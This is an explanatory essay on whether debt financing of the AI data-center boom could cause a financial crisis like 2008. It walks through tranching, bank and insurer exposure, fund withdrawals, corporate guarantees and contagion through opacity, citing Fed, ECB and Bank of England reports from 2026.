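Banks began by pooling mortgages and dividing the income from each pool into slices. In a $100 million pool, a bottom slice of $5 million might take the first losses, a middle slice of $15 million the next, and a top slice of $80 million the last. If the mortgages lose 10%, the bottom slice loses all its value, the middle slice loses a third and the top slice loses nothing.

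Banks then bought middle slices from many pools and cut them up again, into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). If every pool loses 10%, every middle slice loses a third, so a CDO holding $100 million of them loses $33 million. If its lower slices can absorb only $20 million, the other $13 million comes out of its $80 million top slice. Investors in that slice lose 17%, although the mortgages lost only 10%. The rating agencies had given the top slice their highest grade because they assumed that the pools were unlikely to suffer heavy losses at the same time.

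AI financing has an equivalent of the first round of slicing. The Fed found that builders now raise money through structured credit and project finance as well as ordinary bonds, according to 樊. Slicing protects investors only weakly here, because ten data centers may have only three tenants between them, and all three depend on demand for AI. But an investor in Hyperion's bonds knows the campus and the tenant, whereas the buyer of a CDO owned tiny parts of thousands of mortgages and could not realistically check them.

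It is unclear how much AI debt investors have repackaged a second time, as CDOs did with mortgage bonds. CDOs also multiplied losses because default swaps let investors bet on the same mortgages many times over. The market for default swaps on AI companies is still small.

Household debt is also below its historical median relative to GDP, and most homeowners have a large stake in their homes, according to 樊's account of the Fed's report. People could lose their jobs and savings in an AI slump, but they would not be as deep in debt as they were when house prices slumped.

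### What the banks have at stake

At the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for each dollar of its own capital, so a fall of just over 3% in the assets' value was enough to ruin it.

Banks can absorb much larger losses now. In November, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient and reported that banks' regulatory capital was near record highs. It also reported that banks had large paper losses on fixed-rate assets, and these losses grow when long-term interest rates rise.

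According to EconoTimes, the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, part of it to utilities. A utility can repay a bank from the electricity bills of customers other than data centers.

Bank loans to private credit funds are also safer than their total size suggests. Suppose a fund makes $100 million of loans with $60 million from a bank and $40 million from its own investors. If the loans lose 25%, the investors lose $25 million and the bank is repaid in full. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 40%. A fund that lends only to data-center developers could conceivably lose that much, but a fund that lends to many industries probably would not.

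This kind of lending may still leave banks with too little capital for a bad slump. The main capital ratio in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* compares a bank's common equity with its risk-weighted assets, so a bank needs less capital for assets that regulators consider safe. A loan to a fund whose investors take the first losses often counts as safer than a direct loan to the same companies. Banks therefore have a reason to lend to data centers through funds, which makes the final borrower harder for outsiders to see.

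The Fed's yearly stress test gives some idea of the losses banks could absorb. In the 2025 test, 22 large banks kept their capital above the minimum despite more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses. If banks lost 10% of their $1 trillion of AI exposure, they would lose $100 billion, less than a fifth of the losses in the test. But an AI slump severe enough to cause such losses would probably also cause losses on credit card and office loans, and some banks might hold much more AI debt than others.

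Banks in the euro area are not materially exposed to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other lenders, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The ECB had already warned in May that Europe would be at risk if its exposure to North American private credit grew (Ara, 2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put bank lending to private equity and private credit at $497 billion in mid-2025, according to the research firm Continuum Economics, which did not consider that a major problem for global banking. The figure covers loans for every industry, so the part that depends on data centers must be smaller, though AI companies have borrowed a great deal since then.

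### Insurers, funds and pensions

High-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier debt. The Fed also names business development companies (BDCs), American investment funds that lend mostly to small and midsize companies. Pension funds have also bought stakes in SPVs. These investors differ in how soon they might have to pay out money and in who would bear their losses.

| Holder | When it must pay out | Who bears its losses |
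|---|---|---|
| High-yield bond funds | Usually on any business day | The fund's investors |
| BDCs that do not trade on an exchange | Usually each quarter, up to a limit | The fund's investors, then its lenders |
| Life insurers | Over many years, though some customers can leave early for a fee | The owners first, then other insurers, taxpayers and some customers |
| Pension funds | Over decades | Employers, taxpayers or pensioners |

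Nobody has published a full account of how much AI debt each group of investors holds. The finance professor Joao Gomes complained about this gap in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026), where he wrote that the Fed's new challenge was complexity and financial innovation. The Fed has since named the main groups.

Life insurers deserve the most attention, because they owe fixed sums to ordinary people and have relatively little capital of their own. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the largest American life insurers had more debt relative to their capital in May 2026 than in at least three quarters of past periods. The November report again found this ratio high by historical standards. Continuum Economics says that insurers also hold a lot of private credit and that a recession would be the most likely cause of serious losses on it.

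An insurer would still need to have lent heavily to data centers before losses on those loans could ruin it. Suppose its capital is 8% of its assets and it loses 40% on its AI loans. As with a bank, it fails only if those loans make up at least a fifth of its assets.

Drall and Granato argue in *Private Credit's State Backstop* that when a life insurer fails, taxpayers bear most of the cost. Most never notice, because the money goes through the tax system. Licensed insurers must join a guaranty association in each American state. When a member fails, the association covers its policies up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity (a contract that pays an income in retirement), and bills the surviving insurers for any shortfall. Many states then let those insurers subtract the payment from their state taxes, often a fifth of it each year for five years.

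Suppose a failed insurer falls $1 billion short. The other insurers cover the shortfall, then pay $200 million less in tax each year for five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those tax savings are worth about $866 million today, so taxpayers bear 87% of the cost and the surviving insurers 13%.

The share is smaller in states that allow a smaller deduction or none, and customers whose policies exceed the limit may lose money too. States also cap what an association can charge its members each year, so paying for a very large failure might take a long time. Even so, the arrangement gives customers little reason to ask what their insurer does with their money. An insurer can put more into risky private loans than careful customers would accept, and its owners keep the extra income if the loans do well.

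This resembles 2008, when taxpayers ended up bearing risks that investors had been paid to take. But life insurers usually fail slowly, so the losses could be large and unfair without causing a panic.

### Money that lenders can demand back

The crisis of 2008 moved quickly because banks had paid for long-term assets with very short-term loans. An investment bank might buy $100 million of mortgage securities and borrow $95 million of the price overnight, using the securities as collateral and renewing the loan every day. If lenders became nervous and offered only $80 million, the bank had to find $15 million by the evening. It sold securities, their price fell, and lenders cut their offers again.

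Most holders of AI debt, like Hyperion's bondholders, can sell it but cannot demand early repayment. This is probably the biggest difference between AI financing and the mortgage market of 2007.

High-yield bond funds are one weaker point because they promise investors their money within days, although their bonds may take longer to sell at a fair price. If many investors withdraw at once, a fund's manager will probably sell whatever is easiest to sell, including bonds of companies unrelated to AI. The ECB warns that rising leverage and withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash.

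BDCs already face such withdrawals. In May the Federal Reserve reported that investors had asked to withdraw much more money from some BDCs because they doubted the quality of the loans, and that some funds had restricted withdrawals. It thought the danger to the financial system was limited. By November, according to 樊, BDC prices had fallen, funds were still restricting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in.

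A limit on withdrawals protects a fund from having to sell loans in a hurry. Suppose investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.2 billion in one quarter, and the fund's rules let it pay only $500 million. It needs to sell far fewer loans, but the investors who didn't get their money may ask again next quarter, and others may join them in case the wait gets longer. The fund also has less to lend, so a developer who counted on it for the next loan may have to look elsewhere, and construction could stop even without any forced sales.

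Hedge funds most resemble the investment banks of 2008, because they borrow heavily and often for short periods. In November the Fed reported that their leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a small number of funds. They use this leverage to trade government bonds, interest-rate contracts and shares, so they are more likely to spread a fall in AI shares to other markets than to suffer directly from an empty data center.

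Banks and insurers look fairly safe from sudden withdrawals. American banks rely much less on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw first, than they did in 2022 and early 2023. Life insurers have been raising more money from sources other than traditional policies, and investors can withdraw some of that money sooner, but the Fed says the amounts are still small compared with the insurers' main investments.

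### Promises to cover losses

Many banks in 2008 thought they had insured themselves against bad mortgages. The insurer AIG had sold default protection on more than $400 billion of debt and set aside very little to pay claims. Its contracts required it to hand over cash when the debt fell in price or its own credit rating dropped, even if nobody had defaulted. It ran out of cash the day after Lehman went bankrupt, and the US government eventually committed about $182 billion to keep it going.

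Default swaps on AI companies are still tiny by comparison. Regulators also now require large dealers to exchange collateral on most swaps, which makes it harder for a seller to promise far more than it can pay.

The closer counterpart to AIG is a technology company that guarantees others' debts. These guarantees total about $220 billion, and nearly half of that is Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus. Like AIG, Nvidia would probably have to pay just when its own business was suffering.

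Nvidia's guarantee, however, requires it to pay only if its customer fails to, whereas AIG's contracts required it to pay as soon as prices fell. Nervous investors therefore could not drain Nvidia's cash merely by selling bonds. Nvidia and Meta also earn large profits from their own businesses, while AIG had promised far more than the cash it could raise.

The Fed says large technology firms might therefore absorb losses that began at weaker companies. Their shareholders would suffer, but the financial system would benefit because stronger companies would bear the losses. Banks in 2008 also expected losses to move to strong companies, but they misjudged which companies were strong. There is much better reason to believe that Nvidia and Meta are strong enough, as long as they don't make many more such promises.

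Banks can also protect themselves through synthetic risk transfers, which the ECB examines in a separate part of its review. A bank keeps its loans and pays an investment fund to cover the first losses on them, for example the first $80 million on $1 billion of loans. Funds often hand over the money in advance, so the bank doesn't have to trust them to pay later, as banks did with AIG. But if a fund borrowed that money from another bank, some of the risk has only moved to that bank. It is not clear how much of the protection covers AI loans.

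### Spreading through doubt

One lender's losses can also hurt lenders that have lost nothing. Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of loans, and one of them has lost half of its money on a data center. If banks know which one, they stop lending to it and keep lending to the other nine. If they don't know, each fund has a one in ten chance of being the bad one. A bank that cannot accept that much risk will refuse all ten, so a loss of $50 million cuts off funds with nearly $1 billion of loans.

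Fed governor Michael Barr warned that opacity makes selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports. The Bank of England thinks the links between AI companies and their lenders make it increasingly likely that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread to another.

The ECB says circular financing also makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge, and that interlinked ownership makes the financing opaque. Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that the ECB concluded a fall in technology shares could spread to credit markets because the boom relies increasingly on borrowing.

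Central banks could reduce this doubt by publishing better figures on who owns what. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said its staff had begun to model what would happen if AI disappointed. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said Europe would need new rules for lenders other than banks as it relied more on them (Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026)).

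In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 20 of 23 people working in financial markets named AI among the main risks to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. Their worries included share prices, cyberattacks and AI's complicated financing, so the survey doesn't show that most of them expected a credit crisis.

### The volatility of autumn 2026

A fall in stock prices in November partly tested these fears. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, according to Morningstar. That is about 18 times the $220 billion that lenders lost in the hypothetical example of widespread AI defaults. It is also as much as Noam says shareholders lost in the entire telecom bust, although the stock market is now several times larger.

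Prices partly recovered, and no financial crisis followed. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had worsened the falls by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited and the British financial system was resilient. This fits Authers' view that paper losses do much less harm than losses on loans. It also counts against the idea that the system was so fragile that any large fall in AI shares would cause a crisis.

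Credit markets had absorbed an unusual number of new bonds earlier in the year. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on November 6, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs, but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on government bonds. Investors in the euro area had bought the new bonds without difficulty, she wrote. She expected much more AI borrowing, from a wider range of companies.

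The Bank of England is less sure that governments will avoid the damage. It estimates that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-center operators together are borrowing more than the British government, and thinks AI investment may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. In a worse shock, it says, investors who lost money on shares might have to sell government bonds too. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing had already helped push up French government yields that autumn, though more because of French politics than AI.

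Governments might also be less able to help than they were in 2008, because they owe more. When AIG ran out of cash, the United States could borrow cheaply to rescue it. By November 2026 government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest in almost two decades.

The fall in shares and the wave of new bonds did not test what would happen if a large data-center borrower defaulted. Investors can see share prices every second, and in November they saw the worst of the fall within days. But private credit managers usually value their funds' loans once a quarter, partly by their own judgment, so investors might not know for several months how much they had lost on an empty data center.
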